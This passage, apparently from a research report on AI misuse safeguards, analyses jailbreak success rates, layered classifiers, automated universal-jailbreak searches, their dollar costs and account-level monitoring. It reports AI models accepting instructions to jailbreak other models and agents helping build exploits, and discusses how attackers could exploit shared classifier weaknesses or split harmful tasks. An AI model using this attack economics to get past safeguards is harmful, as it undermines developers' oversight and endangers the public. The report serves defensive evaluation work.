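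One of the three was a jailbreak that somebody had shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unmodified on the new model, succeeded every time and took an attacker about 15 minutes of effort. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes. Struppek and colleagues describe the attackers as low-skill because the attacks were simple, but FAR.AI's own researchers carried them out, and the report doesn't describe a trial with novices. Copying a public jailbreak requires little skill, but developing one of the others in 45 minutes may require more skill than the short time suggests.

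Automation would add almost nothing here, because a fixed piece of text that works on nearly every request already gives a low-skill actor a universal jailbreak. An automated attacker could save at most 15 minutes. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports consistent results, with jailbreaks reducing performance by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6. The paper recommends that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to reduce a model's performance.

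Kimi K3.1 Pro is a similar case to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% under one short, reusable attack.

These results could mean that refusal training is inherently brittle, or that some developers put little work into it. The old jailbreak favours the second reading, since DeepSeek could have trained its new model against an attack that was already public. The contrast between Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 also favours it, though the reasoning-model study didn't separate trained refusals from any other safeguards on the hosted targets. Good refusal training can apparently greatly reduce how often an attack works, but it is less clear whether it can make successes rare enough to stop software that keeps retrying indefinitely.

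### Tests of current models

Tests of current models often measure a whole service, which makes it hard to tell how much refusal training contributes. In November 2026, Gray Swan estimated the chance of a break per attempt for chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The tracker's overview does not state whether the developers' classifiers were running, so a low rate could reflect trained refusals, classifiers or both. In Gray Swan's competition that month, in which people attacked 24 models, the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

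The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026 measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones of the same type. The score gives refusals more weight, but it also counts answers to harmless requests because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first. The index combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

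Only the proprietary models keep any classifiers in these tests, so their scores reflect the whole service, while an open-weight model's score reflects its own refusals. A proprietary model may therefore score higher without having better refusal training.

Larger automated campaigns also find some weakness in strong models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers three Claude models, 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. It counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies agreed. All three models resisted most attacks, but in some part of the results for each model, attacks succeeded at least 10% of the time. The study concludes that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

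*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers drew biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns, with success rates as high as 88%. These rates are hard to compare with Gray Swan's single-digit ones because the tests differ in models, attacks and number of turns, and probably also in what counts as dangerous information.

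### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt offers less protection than it seems to. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

The subtracted term is the chance that all K attempts fail. At Gray Swan's 1.4% success rate per attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra, 100 attempts all fail about 24% of the time, so the attacker has about a 76% chance of at least one successful jailbreak. At the 5.7% rate for Gemini 4 Neon, 50 attempts give about a 95% chance.

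| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 76% |
| 2.3% | 21% | 69% | 90% |
| 5.7% | 44% | 95% | 99.7% |

Real attempts are not independent, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that the formula may not hold when requests differ in difficulty or attackers adapt. Differences in difficulty make the formula overstate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose that attempts succeed 70% of the time on 2% of requests and never on the other 98%. The average is still 1.4% per attempt, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts at a randomly chosen request succeeds is now only about 2%, instead of 76%, because repetition doesn't help on the requests that never break. Any variation in difficulty lowers this chance, but a published average isn't enough to calculate by how much, because a model that is slightly weak on every request can have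 the same average as one that is very weak on a few.

Attackers benefit from adapting to a model's replies. The reasoning models in Hagendorff and colleagues' study used each reply to plan the next message, so a failed attempt could make the next one more likely to succeed. An adaptive attacker can also drop an approach that keeps failing, while resending the same text teaches an attacker little. The developer of a hosted model adapts too, and may ban the account or patch the weakness before the attacker has made many attempts.

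One break is also seldom enough. Suppose a project needs ten separate answers, each requiring its own break. If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success, 100 independent attempts per answer give only about a 6% chance of getting all ten. But software can keep trying until it has all ten, which takes about 714 attempts in total on average, or about 175 at a 5.7% success rate. A program can make 714 attempts overnight, though a person would find that many exhausting. This calculation doesn't account for the program also having to recognise which answers are correct.

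### Attacking models' own refusals

An automated attacker is often an AI model following instructions to attack another model. A request to persuade another model to explain how to make a weapon is itself harmful, and the attacking model should arguably refuse it. By this standard, the attackers in Hagendorff and colleagues' study failed before their targets did, because they accepted the task. The researchers argue that developers should train models against being used to jailbreak other models, as well as against being jailbroken.

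The attackers sometimes showed signs of refusal. DeepSeek-R1 would recognise that its target had given in, cite ethical or safety constraints and withdraw, but by then the harmful answer was already in the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually thanked the target and asked nothing more, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail. Qwen3 235B often revealed its plans to the target or got confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Its poor results seem to come more from incompetence than from reluctance to cause harm, and a better model might not make the same mistakes.

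Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which more capable reasoning models become better at undermining other models' safeguards. Their experiment gives this only modest support, because it compared four models from different companies rather than successive generations of one model, and one of the four mostly failed. Target models also improve between generations. Whether attackers improve faster is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between developers.

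Training models to refuse all such work would also obstruct the developers and independent testers who use AI models to find weaknesses in other models. An attacker needs only one willing model. The most successful attacking model in the study, DeepSeek-R1, was open-weight, so anyone could have run it and removed whatever refusals it had. Refusals by hosted models can at best deny attackers the strongest assistants. That could help a lot if those assistants are much better at finding jailbreaks, and the gap between nine and 63 requests in this study suggests that the choice of attacking model matters.

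### What refusal training is still worth

Relying on refusal training is risky because automated retries are cheap. Suppose a developer improves its training so that the chance of a break on each attempt falls from 1.4% to 0.14%. The ten-answer project then takes about 7,140 attempts instead of 714. A person would find 714 attempts tedious and 7,140 hopeless, but an attacker using software would only pay somewhat more. The tenfold improvement therefore gains the developer little unless something else makes attempts costly. With models like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attackers avoid even this small expense because one public text works almost every time.

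Few people propose relying on refusal training alone. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* treats it as one of five safeguard practices, along with training data filtering, monitoring, access control and pre-release evaluations. People disagree about how much it adds to the other four.

Refusal training can stop people who ask once and give up. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused almost everyone who asked directly, and someone acting on impulse may not try again. Automation reduces this benefit because a person who would never spend an evening searching for a jailbreak might still use a tool that does the searching, which would make them as persistent as any expert. Refusals would then stop only people who didn't know about the tool or didn't bother to get it.

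Attackers also leave a trail when a hosted model refuses their requests. In the reasoning-model study, the judges counted about 5,050 refusals in 25,200 replies. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attacker that provoked the fewest, drew 801 in 630 conversations, more than one per conversation. Attacks on the most resistant target, Claude 4 Sonnet, left by far the clearest trail, because it refused in half of its replies, while DeepSeek-V3 refused in only 4%. A developer can record these refusals cheaply. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying and notes, among other things, whether it refused.

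The trail of failed attempts restores some of the value that refusal training loses when retries are free. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a service bans an account after 20 failed attempts. At a success rate of 1.4% per attempt, the ten-answer project involves about 704 failures and uses up 35 accounts. At 0.14%, it uses up more than 350. The tenfold improvement hardly affected the software's running costs, but it multiplies the number of accounts needed by ten, and creating accounts may be much harder to automate than writing prompts. Better refusal training is therefore worth most to developers who act on refusals. It doesn't have this benefit on an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer, where nobody else sees the failures, or against a finished universal jailbreak, which produces no refusals.

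Refusal training also affects agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. When an open-weight agent runs outside its developer's control, its trained refusals may be the only safeguard left. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that refusal rates varied considerably between models and between hacking campaigns. In tests conducted jointly with the UK AI Security Institute and published by NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits as an agent.

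A long task gives an agent many chances to refuse, which can work against an attacker who uses one. If the agent had an independent 2% chance of refusing at each of 50 steps, it would finish only about 36% of the time. The true figure would be higher, though, because an agent that accepts the first step will probably accept most of the later ones. The operator can also restart the agent, or remove its refusals if the model is open-weight. Refusals are therefore better at stopping an agent from doing harm its operator never intended than at stopping a deliberate attack. They may still hinder a deliberate attack if the agent stops halfway, since the victim may have noticed the intrusion by then.

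## Experiments with automated attackers on layered safeguards

When a developer runs safety classifiers in addition to training the model to refuse, an attacker needs a prompt that gets the model to comply, looks harmless to the classifiers and still produces a useful answer. These aims conflict because a disguise that hides a request from a classifier can also confuse the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on Claude Opus 4 with a set of hard science questions. The model got 74.2% right normally, 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. The researchers found the gap between the two disguises worrying because it suggests that attackers can find others that reduce accuracy less.

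Classifiers also give attackers less to learn from. An attacking program can usually use the wording of a model's refusal, but a classifier typically reveals only whether it blocked the request. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), this defeats most earlier attack software, which needed more detailed feedback.

Classifiers' main weakness is that they are usually smaller than the models they protect, so a model may understand a disguised request that its classifier does not. A more capable model can therefore be easier to attack if its developer doesn't improve the classifiers too. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

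### Constitutional Classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of this kind of defence. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about allowed and forbidden content. The first version, from early 2025, had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Red-teamers found only one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, but the system added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited how widely Anthropic could use it.

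Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the request classifier with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the question and the model's answer together while the answer is being written, because some answers look harmful only alongside the question. They then added a screening classifier that uses less compute, so that the exchange classifier runs only on suspicious exchanges. Finally, they replaced the screening classifier with a linear probe, a very simple calculation on the model's internal activity. The model has already computed that activity, so the probe needs almost no extra compute.

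Paid red-teamers attacked each system, trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | High-risk attacks per million attempts | Running cost, relative to the first row | Real traffic refused |
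|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| 2026 production version, with probe | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions. If the system in the first row uses about as much compute as the original classifiers did, the new version adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

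The evidence that the new system costs less is much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk attacks on the older system in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts in the later test would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Four of the 13 were universal, so even if the new system were no better than the old one, there would be about a one-in-three chance of finding no universal jailbreak in the later test. The tests also used different questions and rewards. It is fairly safe to conclude that the new system is at least roughly as robust as the old one at a small fraction of the cost.

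The drop in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05% with the original 0.38%, but their own test of the older design gave 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new design. The 0.05% figure, or one request in 2,000, comes from a month in which the classifiers ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything, and some of those requests may have been harmful. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers it was compared with, so scientists are probably affected by a disproportionate share of the mistakes. A developer can also accept more false refusals in exchange for more protection, as Anthropic later did with Fable 5.

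No one in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A system's resistance to people working by hand is therefore weak evidence that it would resist experts with automated tools.

### When layers multiply protection

Suppose a service has three layers, and each misses 10% of harmful attempts. If the layers make their mistakes independently, an attempt gets past all three with probability

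0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. If all three miss exactly the same attempts, the second and third layers add nothing and 10% get through.

Even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit of layering. Suppose 2% of attempts use a trick that none of the layers can detect, and the layers make the rest of their mistakes independently. Each layer still misses 10% of attempts overall, so testing the layers individually would give the same results as before. But about 2% of attempts now get past all three layers, twenty times as many as if the layers were fully independent. An automated attacker would do even better, because it can keep whatever works and soon use that trick in most of its attempts.

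Layers tend to share weaknesses when developers build them from similar models, train them on the same examples or give them the same information. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Two classifiers built from separate language models scored the exchanges fairly similarly. The probe's scores differed more from a classifier's, even though it was trained on the same kind of data, presumably because it uses the model's internal activity instead of the text. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute.

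This is useful evidence that different kinds of layers make different mistakes. But the attacks came from people trying to beat other systems. Someone attacking the combined system would look for inputs that fool both parts, and an average over old attacks can't show how hard those are to find.

The number of layers is also a poor guide to protection. The exchange classifier alone did better than the two separate classifiers before it, because each of those checked only part of the conversation. The production system's second stage is only a partial layer, since it checks the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the probe sends it and can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe misses. It mainly reduces false refusals, which lets Anthropic make the probe more sensitive.

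The work that layers create for an attacker also depends on whether the attacker can beat them one at a time. Suppose each of three layers takes 100 attempts on average to beat. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked an attempt might need about 300 attempts. One who learns only whether the whole system gave a useful answer might need about a million, if success against one layer doesn't help with the others. Automation makes 300 attempts trivial, but a million would be expensive and conspicuous. Developers therefore have a reason to hide which layer blocked a request, though this also keeps honest users from learning why the service refused them.

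A working layer can also hide a weak one. In GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, the classifiers hid the gap in the model's refusals that SecureBio reported. Developers can only find such gaps by testing each layer with the others switched off.

### The rise in expert time

Between the UK AI Security Institute's two tests of biological misuse safeguards, the expert work needed for a jailbreak rose about 40-fold, from ten minutes to more than seven hours. The institute attributes this to added layers of safeguards, including classifiers, and to companies fixing universal jailbreaks faster, though it still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

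Part of the increase is because a publicly known weakness was enough to break the first model, while the second required a new jailbreak. If somebody published that jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only ten minutes, as long as the developer hadn't fixed it yet.

Biology is also one of the most heavily defended fields. In a comparison in *State of Jailbreaks*, jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute also found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the test doesn't measure whether a novice could get or use accurate information.

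Newer results are sparse. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. If hacking safeguards once took minutes to break, as the earlier comparison suggests, six hours is a big improvement, but the article doesn't give an earlier time for the same requests. It also describes the team using its own software to send thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed system, which eventually gave instructions for making a lethal mixture at home. The red team's later posts, which AISI lists up to late November 2026, mostly cover models' own misbehaviour and the monitoring of AI agents, so the 40-fold figure is still based on two models.

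### FAR.AI's automated search

Expert hours are hard to compare between testers, so FAR.AI estimated a price instead. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* tests the same automated attacks on several companies' models. The toolkit contains 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from published papers, public code and online forums. These can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. FAR.AI drew 1,000 of the attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together 500 more by hand.

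The targets were 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and half were openly malicious. FAR.AI used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to help write the requests. It used open-weight models to rate the technical ones because proprietary models often refused. Someone building a similar toolkit for misuse could use these models in the same way.

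Each attack was first tested on eight requests in a field. If it succeeded on at least half, it was tested on 24 others, and if it again succeeded on at least half, it was tested on all 72 requests in that field. An attack that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak. An answer counted as a success only if three AI graders agreed that it complied, was relevant and contained enough of the expected harmful detail.

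| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

Expert guidance helped even more than these totals suggest, because the expert made half as many attacks. The share of attacks that were universal in at least one field rose from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5, and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker would have to try about 16 random attacks on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, but would probably succeed with the first or second from the expert's list.

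Much of this expertise would be easy to put into software. The red-teamer mainly chose a small set of effective building blocks and did not tailor the attacks to any model. Expert-guided attacks did best where random ones already did fairly well. A program that tracked its successes could probably learn many of the same preferences, though FAR.AI didn't test this.

Both searches found nothing against the two strongest models, so expertise made no visible difference there. FAR.AI got the same result for those models' predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the July result was probably not limited to one release. Progress elsewhere was uneven. The expert's attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3, or weaker, in the other four fields.

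### What the dollar figures measure

The averages of $58 and $278 are FAR.AI's spending on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to be sure that it works, so FAR.AI also estimated the cost of trying each attack on eight requests and then checking the promising ones on about 100. This estimate also accounts for many of the jailbreaks being near-copies.

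| Field | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

Individual figures depend heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* uses the simple average and gives $24 for cyber on Grok 4.5, compared with $206 here. Almost anyone could afford either amount. When FAR.AI varied its assumptions, the amounts changed but the order of the models did not.

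The announcement also says the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 works in every field, but the technical results don't support this. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models, and most of the jailbreaks it found worked in only one field.

Even the biology result may overstate the models' resistance to attack. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the graders had missed about a third of the successful biology attacks. If the graders missed successes at random, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses probably weren't random, because the search found universal jailbreaks for explosives even though the graders missed 27% of successes there. But some biology jailbreaks could still have fallen just below the threshold.

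The $14,200 figure for the strongest models is a minimum that depends on how long FAR.AI searched, and the real cost could be far higher. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, so an attacker searching the same way should expect to need more than 300 attempts. FAR.AI converts this kind of limit into dollars. If it had tried ten times as many attacks without success, the minimum would have been roughly ten times higher for the same models.

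It could also be far lower for other kinds of attacker. FAR.AI left out software that adapts to the target's responses, because running it on so many requests would have cost too much. The UK AI Security Institute used such software in its February 2026 attacks, which cost about $330 in queries against Anthropic's classifiers and $210 against the input classifier on GPT-5. Those figures exclude the months of development, as well as the replacement accounts that an attacker without the institute's exemption from bans would need.

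FAR.AI's prices also cover only the use of the models. They leave out accounts and labour, and FAR.AI assumes the attacker already has the toolkit. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were accurate or would help anyone cause harm. It argues, reasonably, that the difference between the models is too large for this to change their ranking, but the prices don't measure how much a buyer would gain.

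### The Minimal Standard and later rankings

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the ranking. Under this standard, developers should use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found version of the listed attacks reliably gets dangerous help with weapons or hacking. Several developers already use defences that would meet the standard and have described them publicly. FAR.AI recommends monitoring a model's reasoning and internal activity, filtering requests and answers independently, training models to put developers' instructions above users', and testing attacks in combination.

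A model that fails the standard is clearly behind its competitors, but one that passes may still be insecure. FAR.AI acknowledges this and notes that it held some attacks back. A developer could also train against the listed building blocks and pass without making its model much safer against other attacks, unless FAR.AI keeps changing the test, as it plans to. Although the standard is a low bar, two of the four models failed it, so it is still useful to a government deciding which AI services to buy.

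Developers and governments have no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models, as the GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading individual jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). FAR.AI's test provides good evidence of how widely jailbreaks work but very little of how much capability they unlock.

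The July ranking predates GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, and later rankings measure other things. Gray Swan's November break rates were higher for Gemini 4 Neon than for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is consistent with FAR.AI's finding that Google's safeguards were weaker than OpenAI's. But break rates can't show whether a universal jailbreak for Gemini still costs a few hundred dollars. The Artificial Analysis index doesn't yet include more sophisticated attacks, which are left for future versions.

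### Whether one discovery is enough for everyone

These experiments support two views of low-skill actors. The optimistic view is that layered safeguards keep them out of the best-defended models for now. FAR.AI's toolkit is about what a determined amateur might assemble from public material, and it found no working attack against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's software did beat strong classifiers, but even experts found it hard to build or reproduce. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was until recently fairly pessimistic about effective defences against people trying to do maximum harm with AI. He therefore had no obvious inclination to find that safeguards were strong.

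On the pessimistic view, the cost of discovery hardly matters because it only has to be paid once. If a group spends $200,000 on a universal jailbreak and sells it to 1,000 people, each pays $200. Attackers can also reuse a jailbreak on a later model without paying for discovery again, as Struppek and colleagues did with an old public jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

How far a packaged jailbreak spreads depends on how quickly the developer notices and fixes it. Suppose each use has a 1% chance of leading to an immediate fix. The jailbreak gets about 100 uses on average, whether ten people share it or 1,000 do, so selling it more widely hardly adds to the total misuse. But if the fix takes a day, all 1,000 buyers can use it before it stops working. Wide distribution is therefore most dangerous when developers are slow, or when a single day's use is enough to do harm.

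Packaged software that makes new jailbreaks would be much worse, because every fix would start another search, and each search would give buyers perhaps another 100 uses. FAR.AI's experience suggests that such software would also keep working longer. FAR.AI expected developers to have blocked the exact texts in circulation, so it adapted public techniques instead of copying them, and the underlying ideas still worked on two of the four models. To jailbreak the other two, a seller would need software closer to the institute's, in a form that novices could run on ordinary accounts.

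The optimistic view therefore seems right about the strongest safeguards in late 2026, and the pessimistic view about weaker ones. Attackers can choose which model to target, so strong safeguards on one model protect mainly against misuse that requires abilities the weakly defended models lack. That protection shrinks whenever a more capable model comes out with weak safeguards.

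## Studies of account monitoring and identity checks

An automated search for a jailbreak leaves a record of failed attempts, so cheap automation makes it more important to assess accounts as well as individual requests. Software can write a new prompt for a fraction of a cent, while a new account may require a phone number, a payment card or an identity document.

### From a stored request to a ban

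Monitoring depends on stored requests, answers and classifier decisions, which the developer keeps for a limited period. For Claude Fable 5, that period is 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the company required this retention so that it could research and mitigate jailbreaks. With these records, a developer can detect patterns that build up over days. A developer that has just learned of a jailbreak can also look for everyone who used it in the past month, including people whose requests raised no alarm at the time. If the jailbreak had been in use for six weeks, the records of the first 12 days would be gone.

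The developer then links accounts that one person or group probably controls, using evidence such as shared payment cards, devices or network addresses, sign-ups at the same time, and requests with nearly the same wording. This can wrongly link unrelated users, such as students at one university who share a network address and ask about the same coursework.

The next step is to score each account. The simplest score counts flags, which are requests that a classifier blocked or marked as suspicious. A better score also reflects how the flagged requests relate to each other, because a virologist may be flagged for many different questions, while a program searching for a jailbreak is more likely to send hundreds of variations on one question.

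A high score can lead to stricter classifiers, human review or a ban. The developer may also report the user to the police or other companies. In one case of phishing and scripting, OpenAI disabled the accounts and shared identifying details with industry partners. But a ban only covers the developer's own service. Part of a covert propaganda network kept operating on X after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts.

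### What a search costs in accounts

Let F be the number of flagged requests that a search produces, b the number of flags an account survives, and c the price of a replacement account. The search then costs

(F / b) × c

in accounts. Suppose a search produces 500,000 flagged requests, the developer bans an account after 50 flags, and accounts cost $5. The attacker uses up 10,000 accounts, for $50,000. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attacks of February 2026, which ran on accounts exempt from bans, cost only a few hundred dollars each in queries. If a similar search had to buy accounts on these terms, they would make up about 99% of its cost.

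All the inputs in the table are invented.

| Developer's policy | Flags per account | Accounts used | Price per account | Total cost | Cost each for 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban after 50 flags | 50 | 10,000 | $5 | $50,000 | $50 |
| Also ban linked accounts | 10 | 50,000 | $5 | $250,000 | $250 |
| Check identities, without linking | 50 | 10,000 | $50 | $500,000 | $500 |
| Check identities and ban linked accounts | 10 | 50,000 | $50 | $2.5 million | $2,500 |
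| Ban slowly, after 1,000 flags | 1,000 | 500 | $5 | $2,500 | $2.50 |

Linking accounts raises an attacker's costs because the attacker loses accounts that have hardly been used. When one account in a batch reaches 50 flags, the developer bans the whole batch, so the average account might draw only ten flags before it is banned. Identity checks raise the price of each account and may also limit the supply, since an attacker who could afford 50,000 verified accounts would still have to find 50,000 identities that pass.

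The slow ban is the most worrying row in the table. A program can send 1,000 requests in minutes, so a developer that waits for a person to review each case before suspending the account loses most of the protection. The developer could suspend accounts automatically and have people review them afterwards, but this would interrupt some innocent users.

A lower threshold raises the attacker's costs, but it also gets more innocent users banned. Suppose a biologist makes 1,000 requests a month and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of them, or 20. With a limit of 50 flags a month, the biologist would keep the account, but with a limit of ten, the biologist would be banned about halfway through the month.

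The number of flagged requests is probably the most uncertain input. A search method that needs a tenth as many would cut every total in the table by a factor of ten, while better classifiers would raise the totals.

The last column gives the cost per person when 1,000 people share one finished jailbreak. Even under the strictest policy in the table, each person pays only $2,500, which many criminals could afford. The developer's best response is to find and patch the jailbreak quickly. If it patches each jailbreak within a week, the group must keep paying for new searches, and the $2,500 becomes a weekly expense.

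### Evidence from campaigns to copy models

The largest documented tests of account monitoring involve distillation, the training of one AI model on another's answers. Companies that do this without permission need a great many answers, and therefore many accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed to three Chinese AI companies more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

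Those 24,000 accounts are more than twice as many as the first row of the table requires. At $5 each they would cost $120,000, which is very little for an AI company but a lot for most lone attackers. Needing 10,000 accounts would therefore not stop an organisation with money and staff. The comparison is loose, however. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, but accounts running a jailbreak search would probably attract attention sooner, because requests made for distillation often look ordinary.

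Counting flags on each account would have failed against another campaign. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reported that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. That averages four prompts per user, far below the 50-flag threshold even if a classifier had flagged every prompt. OpenAI still recognised that the prompts shared a pattern. By July 28, about four weeks after the earliest activity, it had found 15,000 suspicious users and said it had fully disrupted the operation.

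Batch-level monitoring can reveal an attacker who spreads requests across many accounts. Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of innocent requests and 25% of an attacker's, and that a million innocent users and 4,000 attacking accounts each make four requests. About 4,000 innocent accounts and 2,700 attacking ones would then have at least one flag, so if the developer banned every flagged account, most of the banned accounts would be innocent. But if similar wording or shared sign-up details let the developer group the attacker's 16,000 requests, it would find about 4,000 flags, compared with the 16 expected from the same number of innocent requests.

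The hard part is working out which accounts belong together. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies a demanding version of this problem, in which 50 colluding accounts each send as many requests as a typical user. The developer may raise a false alarm in at most 1% of weeks without an attack. It can compare the content of requests but has no payment or device data, which makes the test harder than a real developer's task. The test is also much easier in one respect, because the colluders made up 14–50% of the accounts under observation. Fifty colluders among 100,000 accounts would make up 0.05%.

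Developers now ban accounts on a large scale. OpenAI bans whole networks of linked accounts, thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 that draws on OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90–99%. If attackers put in the same effort as before, they would need 10 to 100 times as long to collect the same amount of data. These figures are encouraging, but developers can count only the harvesting they detect. The figures also concern distillation, which needs a steady flow of answers, while a jailbreak search can stop after one success.

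### Catching the search and catching later use

A search uses up accounts, but someone who buys a finished universal jailbreak needs only one and may never raise a flag.

Developers can still catch later misuse by examining conversations after they end, when there is time for a larger model to read the whole exchange. They are more likely to catch projects that take more sessions. If each session has an independent 5% chance of leading to a ban, a project that takes 40 sessions has an 87% chance of ending in a ban before it is finished, while one that takes three has a 14% chance. This kind of monitoring is therefore more useful against a long weapons project than against someone who wants one piece of malicious code.

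Sharing a jailbreak makes later use of it easier to detect. If 1,000 people use the same jailbreak, the developer has many more chances to notice one of them, and it can then search its stored records for the others. Anyone who buys cheap access to a shared jailbreak therefore takes a risk they can't control, since one careless user can expose all the others.

### Harm split into harmless-looking requests

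Some misusers may not need a jailbreak. Someone applying for jobs under a false identity can ask for a cover letter in one conversation and interview answers in another, and neither request looks harmful. Researchers call splitting a task this way decomposition. It directly tests account monitoring, because the harm is visible only across several requests.

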